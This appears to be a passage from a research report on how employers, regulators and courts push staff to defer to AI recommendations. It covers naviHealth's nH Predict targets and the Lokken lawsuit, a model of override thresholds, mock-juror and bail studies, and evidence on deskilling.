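If the system predicted that ten patients would stay a total of 100 days, they could stay no more than 101. A coordinator could let one patient stay five days longer than predicted, provided the others left a total of at least four days early. But a coordinator whose patients were sicker than the system accounted for had no early departures to offset the longer stays.

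Even with typical patients, chance could put her over the limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that the predictions are right on average, the usual prediction is 17 days, and individual stays vary around it with a standard deviation of eight days. For a coordinator with 200 patients a year, the average stay would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.57 days (8/√200). One per cent of 17 days is 0.17. She would miss the 1 per cent target in about 38 years out of 100 and the 3 per cent target in about 18, without having approved a single unjustified day. An employer that sets a narrow target can therefore punish staff for the cases they happen to receive.

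The change from 3 to 1 per cent may have been less severe than it sounds. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home, and these lower the total. The 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth left them out that year, the two targets are not directly comparable.

A naviHealth spokesperson did not dispute that the 1 per cent target existed. She told STAT that it was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several measures, and that supervisors would look into the reasons if someone missed it. She said the company did not apply it to individual patients or use it in isolation to judge an employee. The documents only partly support this account. One listed the target among an individual coordinator's goals for the year, and a presentation to a larger group showed staff's monthly performance against it.

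NaviHealth also pressed staff in several other ways, according to STAT. Coordinators had to discuss the predictions twice with patients and nursing-home staff, and managers logged and audited each conversation. A training document supplied replies to nurses who thought a patient could not leave safely, including the question "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth described the document as a way to draw out evidence for a longer stay. If employees repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date, managers asked whether they needed retraining. One coordinator, who had 27 patients and in one recent week 40, said it was impossible to process every case properly.

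The company also counted patients' appeals against refusals of payment. An appeal usually lengthened the patient's stay by several days. Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, said her supervisor told her that she had too many appeals. Patients decide whether to appeal, so the company was holding coordinators responsible for something they could influence but not control. NaviHealth told STAT that it asked about the reasons for appeals to improve its service.

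Former employees said that missing the length-of-stay target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. NaviHealth dismissed Lynch, the only named example, in 2023 after putting her on a performance plan. The reasons were missed goals, including the length-of-stay target, and late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account supports the claim that the target counted against her, but it does not show that naviHealth would have dismissed her for missing the target alone.

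UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not give employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. It told STAT that it reviews staff on many factors and emphasizes the quality of their work. Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding a patient's condition. They objected to what happened after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, when, as one put it, the prediction became "you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

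naviHealth also barred its first-line reviewers from approving nursing care for certain groups, including most permanent residents of nursing homes, and required them to send these requests to physicians. One current and one former employee told STAT that the physicians almost always refused. naviHealth said that the cases needed a physician's expertise and that it did not know its denial rates. Managers lifted the restrictions in November 2023. The rules show how requiring sign-off can discourage a decision that staff would otherwise make themselves, although they did not require agreement with an AI output.

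### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that nH Predict had taken the place of doctors and that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the tool's predictions. The complaint adds little independent evidence of the discipline and dismissals. The plaintiffs cite STAT's investigation in one passage and make the allegation "upon information and belief" in another, meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand.

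The plaintiffs also gave nH Predict an error rate of 90 per cent, a figure that has spread widely. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the share of challenged denials that patients eventually overturned. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure cannot be applied to all denials, let alone to all predictions. The plaintiffs' claim that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal has a similar weakness, because it comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans.

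In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the remaining dispute is whether it kept that promise. The plaintiffs are patients and their families, so the court will not decide whether naviHealth treated its employees lawfully. The pressure on staff matters only as evidence of how the company reached its decisions.

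The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth asked for records on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its employees. UnitedHealth offered the criteria for evaluating medical directors and documents to show that their pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It objected to releasing the measures used to evaluate coordinators and argued that disciplinary records were private and hard to collect.

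In *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to produce documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators and of medical directors who make recommendations about such care. She found the coordinators' records "directly relevant" and reasoned that changes in incentives and discipline after the company adopted nH Predict could bear on the contract claims. She refused to require disciplinary records for every naviHealth employee.

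The order does not find that naviHealth punished anyone for disagreeing with the system. Elkins expressly left open, until later in the case, whether nH Predict decides coverage. She cited an October 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth changed its contractor and its tool at the same time, so the rise cannot be attributed to nH Predict alone. The rise also began before the targets that STAT described.

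The records could show whether coordinators who exceeded the predictions were more likely to lose bonuses or jobs than colleagues with similar patients. The court extended the deadline for producing them from 30 March to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. But the records may not explain why people were dismissed. A personnel director stated under oath that UnitedHealth's files generally give only a broad code for a departure, such as "voluntary" or "involuntary", and omit managers' notes.

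The case is far from a verdict. In May, Elkins (2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. She set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may change. On 1 September, she allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence, postponed the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps (Elkins, 2026, *Scheduling Order*). The amendment responds to the plaintiffs' argument on damages, made in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members paid too much for plans that used nH Predict. UnitedHealth wants to argue that the law bars such challenges to premiums filed with a regulator.

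### Kaiser's call-centre nurses

The health provider Kaiser Permanente employs nurses in California who advise patients by telephone. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers criticised them or called them to meetings when calls lasted more than 15 minutes, and that call time affected their monthly performance scores. They also had to follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice.

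One nurse recalled a woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer and needed someone to talk to. The nurse cut short her words of comfort because she feared being disciplined for leaving the script. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, said she had not seen anyone lose their job for long calls, though she thought the pressure could drive nurses to quit or retire early. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance and says that people review and oversee its call-centre tools.

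Most of these complaints concern monitoring, not AI advice. Timing nurses can press them to hurry, but it doesn't involve recommending a treatment. From summer to November 2024, Kaiser also tested an AI system that rated the empathy and tone of nurses' voices but gave them no recommendations about patients. Such monitoring may still increase reliance on AI advice indirectly if it leaves nurses less time to question their software's recommendations.

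One account of direct pressure comes from Pa Vue, who has represented colleagues in performance meetings. She told The Markup that she had seen nurses receive lower scores for going against software recommendations on the basis of their professional opinion. The article does not describe the software, which could be an AI system or a fixed set of questions and rules, or give the number of nurses affected or the size of the reductions. Vue's statement is first-hand evidence that such penalties have occurred, but she represents one side of a labour dispute. The nurses' union was starting contract talks in which AI was likely to be an issue.

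### Pressure from outside the employer

Pressure to follow AI advice can also come from regulators. The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi has written about the NarxCare system, in which physicians who prescribe against a patient's risk score can jeopardise their licence. In the United States, state boards grant and revoke medical licences, so doctors might follow the scores out of fear of the regulator even if their hospital tells them to use their own judgement.

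The physician takes a greater risk by prescribing than by refusing. If she prescribes an opioid to a patient with a high risk score and the patient overdoses, the record shows that she disregarded a warning. If she refuses the drug to a patient in severe pain who would have taken it safely, the patient suffers, but her prescribing record looks cautious. An employer can make this imbalance worse by disciplining doctors whom the system flags, or reduce it by defending those who gave good reasons for their decisions. The employer cannot remove the imbalance alone, because it does not control doctors' medical licences.

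### How common are these practices?

Nobody seems to know how many employers penalise staff for overriding AI advice. The Markup reports that over 2,000 nurses answered a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United. Half said their employer used algorithmic systems to analyse health records, and two-thirds said their own assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer's prediction. Neither figure shows how often nurses followed a prediction they thought was wrong, or what happened when they didn't. Nurses worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer a union's survey.

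The known cases are not representative, because they came to light when employees spoke to journalists, patients sued or a union took up the issue, and all three are unusually common in health care. A recruiter who accepts an AI ranking to protect her bonus has little reason to complain, and the rejected applicant may never learn that a ranking existed. Milder forms of pressure, such as a default setting or a tight quota, are even harder to detect because they can look like ordinary software design or management.

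A better estimate would need a representative survey asking employees whether they had ever followed AI advice they believed was wrong, and what they expected to happen if they refused. Researchers would also need to see appraisal criteria and override records, since employees may not know how their employer uses the data it collects about them.

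## How do mandates and incentives change staff decisions?

How sure an employee must be before she overrides an AI system depends partly on what she stands to lose by wrongly overriding it or wrongly deferring to it. An employer can change those losses without changing her opinion of the system's output. The model below illustrates the effect with invented numbers.

### A model of the decision to override

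Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a claim, and a reviewer estimates the probability that the recommendation is wrong as q. She receives blame of size b_o if she overrides a correct recommendation and b_f if she follows a wrong one. Any override, right or wrong, also carries a burden f, which covers the extra work of justifying it and any penalty for disagreeing.

Following the output has an expected cost of q × b_f. Overriding it has an expected cost of f + (1 − q) × b_o. Overriding is cheaper for her only if

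q > (b_o + f) / (b_o + b_f)

The right-hand side is her override threshold, the confidence she needs before disagreeing is worth it.

| Situation | b_o | b_f | f | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no extra cost | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal blame, written reason required | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Blame asymmetry, no extra cost | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Blame asymmetry, written reason required | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
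| Blame asymmetry, penalty for disagreeing | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

In the last row, f equals b_f, so no degree of confidence makes overriding the better choice for the reviewer. Even if she is certain that the output is wrong, she loses as much by overriding it as by following it. This penalty is only a quarter of the blame for a wrong override. If an organisation almost never holds staff responsible for following a wrong output, b_f is close to zero and a very mild penalty can stop overrides altogether.

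Pressure to defer differs from automation bias because it leaves the reviewer's beliefs unchanged. If she overrides the AI only when she is at least 90 per cent sure it is wrong, she will sign a refusal that she is 85 per cent sure is wrong. A colleague with automation bias signs the same refusal because he underestimates the chance that it is wrong. Pressure can also cause inattention. If nothing in the file could make the reviewer 90 per cent sure, she has little reason to read it.

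The model leaves out the reviewer's concern for the claimant. Suppose a wrong decision of either kind also causes her distress of size m. The threshold for overriding becomes (b_o + m + f) / (b_o + b_f + 2m). With m = 10, it falls from 0.90 to 0.63. A conscientious reviewer will therefore override more often than an indifferent one under the same rules, and so will bear the burden of overriding more often.

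Raising the threshold for overriding an AI's output can make decisions worse, even though an employer who audits only the overrides would see an improvement. Suppose a reviewer doubts 100 outputs. She is 60 per cent sure that each of 40 is wrong, 80 per cent sure about each of another 40 and 95 per cent sure about each of the last 20, and her estimates are accurate. With a threshold of 50 per cent, she overrides all 100 and is right 75 times. With a threshold of 90 per cent, she overrides only the last 20 and is right 19 times. The success rate of her overrides rises from 75 to 95 per cent, but her wrong decisions rise from 25 to 57, because she now follows 56 wrong outputs and overrides one correct one.

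The result would be different if the reviewer were overconfident. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a higher threshold might prevent some of those mistakes. A threshold of 0.5 is also not always best for clients. If wrongly refusing a claim does far more harm than wrongly paying one, the reviewer should override a refusal even when she thinks it is probably right.

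### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Blame can come from a manager, a regulator, the press or a court. Several researchers have tried to measure blame in court by asking people to judge invented malpractice cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system advised either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

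Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with another sample of American adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

| AI advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US rating, 2020 | US rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
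| Standard dose | Rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |

Participants gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. That doctor went against both standard practice and the AI, so the low rating could reflect either. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two. In 2020, going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while departing from standard practice lowered it by 0.68. In 2023, the drops were 0.42 and 0.29 points. Participants apparently rated doctors lower for disagreeing with the AI even when the doctor followed standard practice.

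The ratings also give a rough idea of the override threshold. If the distance from the top of the scale represents blame, a doctor who received standard advice in 2020 faced a b_o of 3.13 and a b_f of 1.23. If nothing else were at stake, she would have to be 72 per cent sure that the advice was wrong before rejecting it. The 2023 ratings give 59 per cent. For non-standard advice, the thresholds are 56 and 52 per cent. A rating scale is a crude measure of what a doctor stands to lose, but on these figures jurors' attitudes alone would put the threshold well below the 90 per cent in the illustration, before adding any penalties from an employer.

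Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. The doctors gave an average rating of 6.03 to a colleague who accepted standard advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it, so the pattern also appears among people with medical training. German adults rated the same decisions 5.24 and 4.73.

The experiments leave out much of a real trial. Participants heard no expert witnesses, did not deliberate, and rated how reasonable a decision was instead of reaching a verdict. Every patient had already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very confident that the advice is wrong can reduce the chance of harm by rejecting it, and that this may matter more than how a jury would treat her. In the model, her high q can outweigh the blame asymmetry.

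Bernstein, Baird and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 participants read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of each case, but the AI system's finding varied.

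| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had found lost the support of an additional 17 per cent of participants, compared with one who worked without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls this an "AI penalty". Bernstein attributes it to a belief that AI gets everything right, which would explain why participants became more lenient when they learned that half of the system's alarms were false. That information helped the radiologist much less in the cancer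 case.

These figures do not give the threshold for dismissing an alarm, because it also depends on b_f, the blame for accepting a false alarm, and every radiologist in the experiment had missed a real abnormality. If a false alarm leads only to another scan, the patient is unlikely to sue, so b_f is small. A radiologist worried about lawsuits would then have reason to accept almost every alarm, including many she believed were false.

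Working practices may also affect blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, tested whether the radiologist's behaviour changed how culpable she seemed. According to AJMC (2026), a second reading of the scan might not reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. None of these experiments measured whether doctors change their decisions because they expect a jury to react this way.

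### How a recommendation can protect judges from blame

In the survey described earlier, which Gravett cites, Canadian judges and lawyers preferred using risk tools that many of them thought mediocre. In the model, the tools lowered b_f. But the survey recorded their preferences, not their decisions in particular cases. A judge who thinks a tool is a mediocre predictor in general may still have no reason to think it is wrong about the defendant in front of her, so she can follow it without going against her own judgement.

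Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Court officers scored each defendant on a 24-point checklist that predicted whether the person would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. Before June 2011, an officer could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. A new law then required officers to include the risk level in the call and added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money. High-risk cases had no recommendation.

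The change made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. If recommendations influence judges only by conveying information about risk, adding one should have changed nothing for judges who already knew the risk level. If recommendations also protect judges from blame, adding one should have led them to release more low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

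Albright compared the change in decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, and found that release without money bail rose by about 50 per cent. In a second comparison, between defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, who had almost the same scores, the rise was around 40 per cent. Some of the rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels before the law required officers to mention them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases and, after allowing for the rest, that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases.

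The same pattern appeared among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, even though judges hardly needed a score to see that they were low-risk.

Albright explains these results by which of a judge's mistakes become visible. The public sees the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can know when she jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets her share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. Suppose a wrong release brings her 8 units of blame and a wrong demand for money brings 2. If she considers only blame, she will release only defendants whose risk of misconduct is below 20 per cent. If the recommendation halves the blame for a wrong release, she will accept a risk of up to 33 per cent, although her opinion of each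 defendant hasn't changed.

The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it, because Albright observed judges' decisions, not their fears. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from an elected legislature, which they thought was entitled to set bail policy. Others may have found it easier to accept a default than to give a reason. The reason could be as short as "flight risk", but a judge with only a few minutes for a case might still have noticed the small extra effort.

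The Kentucky evidence also does not directly test the opposite effect, that ignoring a warning increases blame. Albright's evidence for that effect is mostly anecdotal. For example, after a man released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. Angelova and colleagues found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Public attention may have made the judges more worried about the consequences of a lenient mistake, but the arrest could also have made them more pessimistic about defendants in general.

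Staff still have much room to disagree with a recommendation when there is no penalty for ignoring it. Before the law, Kentucky judges granted release without money bail in 32 per cent of all cases. If that rate rose by about half, judges would still be demanding money in roughly half of the cases where the state advised against it.

A formal mandate to use a sentencing risk tool had little effect on judges in Pennsylvania. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that they overwhelmingly disregarded it. Distrust of the tool did not explain this, since even strong supporters of risk assessment disregarded it. Some of the 23 judges and other court officials interviewed did not know that their courts were supposed to use the tool, according to the researcher's summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

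A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This does not necessarily contradict Albright, because a judge who stops requiring money bail from someone who could have paid it changes her decision but not the number of people in jail. The findings do show that large changes in formal decisions may do little for the people affected.

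Judges also have more independence than most employees, and nobody in Kentucky set them a target for how often to follow the recommendations. A nurse or claims reviewer whose manager can discipline her probably has more reason to follow a recommendation than a judge who can dismiss it in two words.

### Which kinds of accountability reduce errors

People follow wrong automated advice even when nobody presses them to. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their gauges were always right. Six times, the aid told them to do something that the gauges or map contradicted. They obeyed it 3.92 times on average, and only one participant never did. The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought its instructions were right about 82 per cent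 of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

The override model cannot explain these errors, because the students had nothing to lose by disagreeing with the aid and the gauges gave them conclusive evidence that it was wrong. Many of the students probably did not check the gauges.

Accountability can reduce inattention by making mistakes matter more, but its effect depends on which mistakes the employer asks about. Suppose the blame for a wrong override (b_o) and the blame for wrongly following the AI (b_f) are both 2, and the fixed burden of overriding (f) is 1. Staff then override only when they think the chance that the AI is wrong is above 0.75. If the employer holds staff equally accountable for both errors and raises the blame for each to 8, this threshold falls to 0.56, because the fixed burden matters less relative to the blame. Staff also gain more by checking. If the employer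 asks only about overrides that went wrong, so that b_o rises to 8 while b_f stays at 2, the threshold rises to 0.90.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports holding staff responsible for getting decisions right, but not setting targets for how often they agree with the AI.

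The results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and found that telling them they would be held accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and those pilots may have been more careful anyway. Professional pilots may also have felt so responsible already that the instructions added little.

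Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which telling users that the final decision was theirs did not help. The reminder gives a recruiter no more time or information, and if she doubts that anyone will examine her decision, it doesn't change b_o or b_f.

Paying people for right answers made them rely less on AI advice in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave, although Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback. Neither team paid participants for agreeing with the AI. Under the model, such a payment would probably increase compliance, since a lost bonus is part of f, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

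### What happened to checking under a productivity mandate

A heavy workload also makes it harder for staff to override an AI, as the earlier example of a time quota showed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the amount of work to check grew rapidly. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged.

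He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
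| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Among the pull requests that a person still reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from a little over half to about 70 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so nearly all of the extra human reviews left no sign of close examination.

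This pattern would be consistent with checking having required more effort, but there are more favourable explanations. For example, a reviewer may have had nothing to add because an AI system had already found the problems. He and colleagues also found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures could miss defects that appear later or make the code harder to maintain.

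The company came close to requiring staff to use AI tools, but the study does not test a requirement to follow what the tools produce. Nobody told reviewers to approve AI-written code or penalised them for rejecting it, although a rejected change would not have counted towards the company's target. The researchers also did not estimate the mandate's effect separately, because it began for everyone on the same date. Output hardly changed at that point and grew as individual developers adopted the tools, so the review load grew because people gradually changed how they worked, not because they responded immediately to the mandate.

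Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues. A rule like this requires engineers only to use the tools. It would also pressure them to defer to the tools if the employer set an output target that they could meet only by accepting most of the suggestions.

### What a direct test would need

None of these researchers kept the AI advice the same while changing the effort or penalty involved in overriding it for only some employees. Albright comes closest, but the Kentucky law introduced a recommendation without varying the penalty for rejecting one. The evidence that blame and effort affect decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much a particular agreement target or override rule changes them.

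Other field studies that Albright cites have the same limitation. Hausman found that US immigration officers released 50 per cent fewer people after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's risk predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied errors in calculating sentencing guidelines, an older kind of advisory system. Judges gave longer sentences when an error made the recommendation too high and shorter ones when it made the recommendation too low. The study is good evidence that wrong official advice changes decisions, but it does not show whether the judges feared blame, trusted the calculation or failed to check it.

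An employer could test directly how an override rule changes decisions by introducing it in some offices before others. For instance, a benefits agency could require written reasons for overrides in a randomly chosen half of its offices, while all offices used the same system on similar claims. Caseworkers would privately rate how likely the output was to be wrong before each decision, and independent reviewers would later check a sample of decisions, including those that agreed with the system. NaviHealth's tighter target for 2023 could provide similar evidence only if some comparable coordinators had kept the old one.

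If the override model is right, caseworkers' private estimates would stay the same and overrides would fall most where staff had moderate doubts. The remaining overrides would be right more often, but staff would also accept more wrong outputs. If the private estimates also moved towards the system's outputs, the rule would be affecting what staff believed as well as what they did. They might be checking less because they no longer expected to override, or persuading themselves that the output was right because they had to follow it. The caseworkers would have to trust that their managers could not see the estimates, since an employee who fears punishment for overriding may be just as reluctant to record her doubts.

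## What does routine deference do to skill and autonomy?

An employee can override an AI system well only if she can tell when it is wrong, and she may lose that ability by routinely following it. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decline, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. Each decision to follow the system may be sensible, but together they weaken the skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds that this problem arises even with a good system, because deferring to advice that is usually right is rational every time but removes the practice through which expertise forms.

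### How compliance could wear down skill

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps by which people learn from experience. The learner looks for relevant evidence, forms a rule, acts on it, sees the result and revises the rule. A caseworker who reads the AI's output first may skip the early steps. If a claimant later wins an appeal, the caseworker learns that the system was wrong, but not whether she would have caught the mistake herself.

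Deferring to the system also sometimes prevents workers from learning whether their own judgement was right. Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant would repay but follows the system's advice to refuse him. Because he never gets the loan, she can't find out whether he would have repaid it.

A loss of skill can make further deference reasonable. Suppose a system is right on 80 per cent of yes/no claims and an experienced caseworker working alone is right on 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that she is right is

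(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

She therefore does best to keep her own answer when she and the system disagree. If years of following the system under pressure lower her accuracy to 75 per cent, the probability that she is right in a disagreement falls to 0.43, and she does best to defer. Her employer could then cite her record as a reason to require deference. But the office would get 80 per cent of claims right by following the system, when she used to get 90 per cent right alone.

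Junior staff may never acquire the skill. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, describes junior lawyers who review AI-written memoranda instead of drafting their own. They need the expertise that drafting was supposed to give them in order to notice that a memorandum omits a binding precedent. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports that AI is already removing some of the entry-level work that large law firms use to train juniors.

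*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) uses the term "never-skilling" for failing to acquire a skill in the first place, alongside "deskilling", or losing a skill, and "mis-skilling", or learning the wrong thing. An employer can detect deskilling when someone starts to fail an assessment they used to pass, and can respond by restoring the lost practice. Never-skilling is harder to notice because a junior has no earlier performance to compare with, and her results may look good as long as the system works.

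### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

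The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years in practice.

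The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the doctors may have been more rushed or seen different kinds of patients. When they used the AI in those months, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, also below the original 28.4 per cent. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it is consistent with something other than lost skill lowering detection both with and without AI. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and those rates may partly have been returning to normal after an unusually good period.

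Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that over-reliance made the doctors less motivated and focused when the AI was off. Marcoccia and colleagues found that participants relied less on AI when they were paid for right answers. They likewise concluded, as quoted in *The Capability Transfer*, that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" to use their own judgement. Patients are worse off either way, but doctors can probably recover their attention more easily than a lost skill.

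A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre from 2021 to 2023 and compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 done without it in similar patients. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve when they worked without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors but no beginners. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cautions that the team included developers of the AI system.

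The adenoma detection rate may not measure what matters most to patients. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that in Okumura and colleagues' data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The AI may have drawn their attention to trivial growths. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that matching did not account for.

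Neither study tested a requirement to follow the AI's advice. The Polish centres came close to requiring its use, since the system turned on automatically, but the researchers do not describe any duty to act on its marks.

### Evidence from other occupations

Some of the most direct recent evidence from another occupation comes from Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment, in which 52 novice software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those with AI assistance later understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. They did not work significantly faster either. The blog Engineer's Codex objects that the researchers tested people immediately after a 35-minute tutorial and did not ask them to write code. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn less from a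 task when AI does it for them, but not what happens over months of work.

Sundaresan and Guler (2025) studied learning in real organisations in *Algorithmic Recommendation Tools and Experiential Learning in Clinical Care*. He and colleagues report that, in this study, adopting clinical recommendation systems was associated with flatter learning curves, meaning that performance improved less with experience. This is a correlation, and organisations that adopt such systems may differ from others in ways that also affect learning.

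Research on pilots suggests which skills are most at risk. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Overriding an AI system takes the same abilities.

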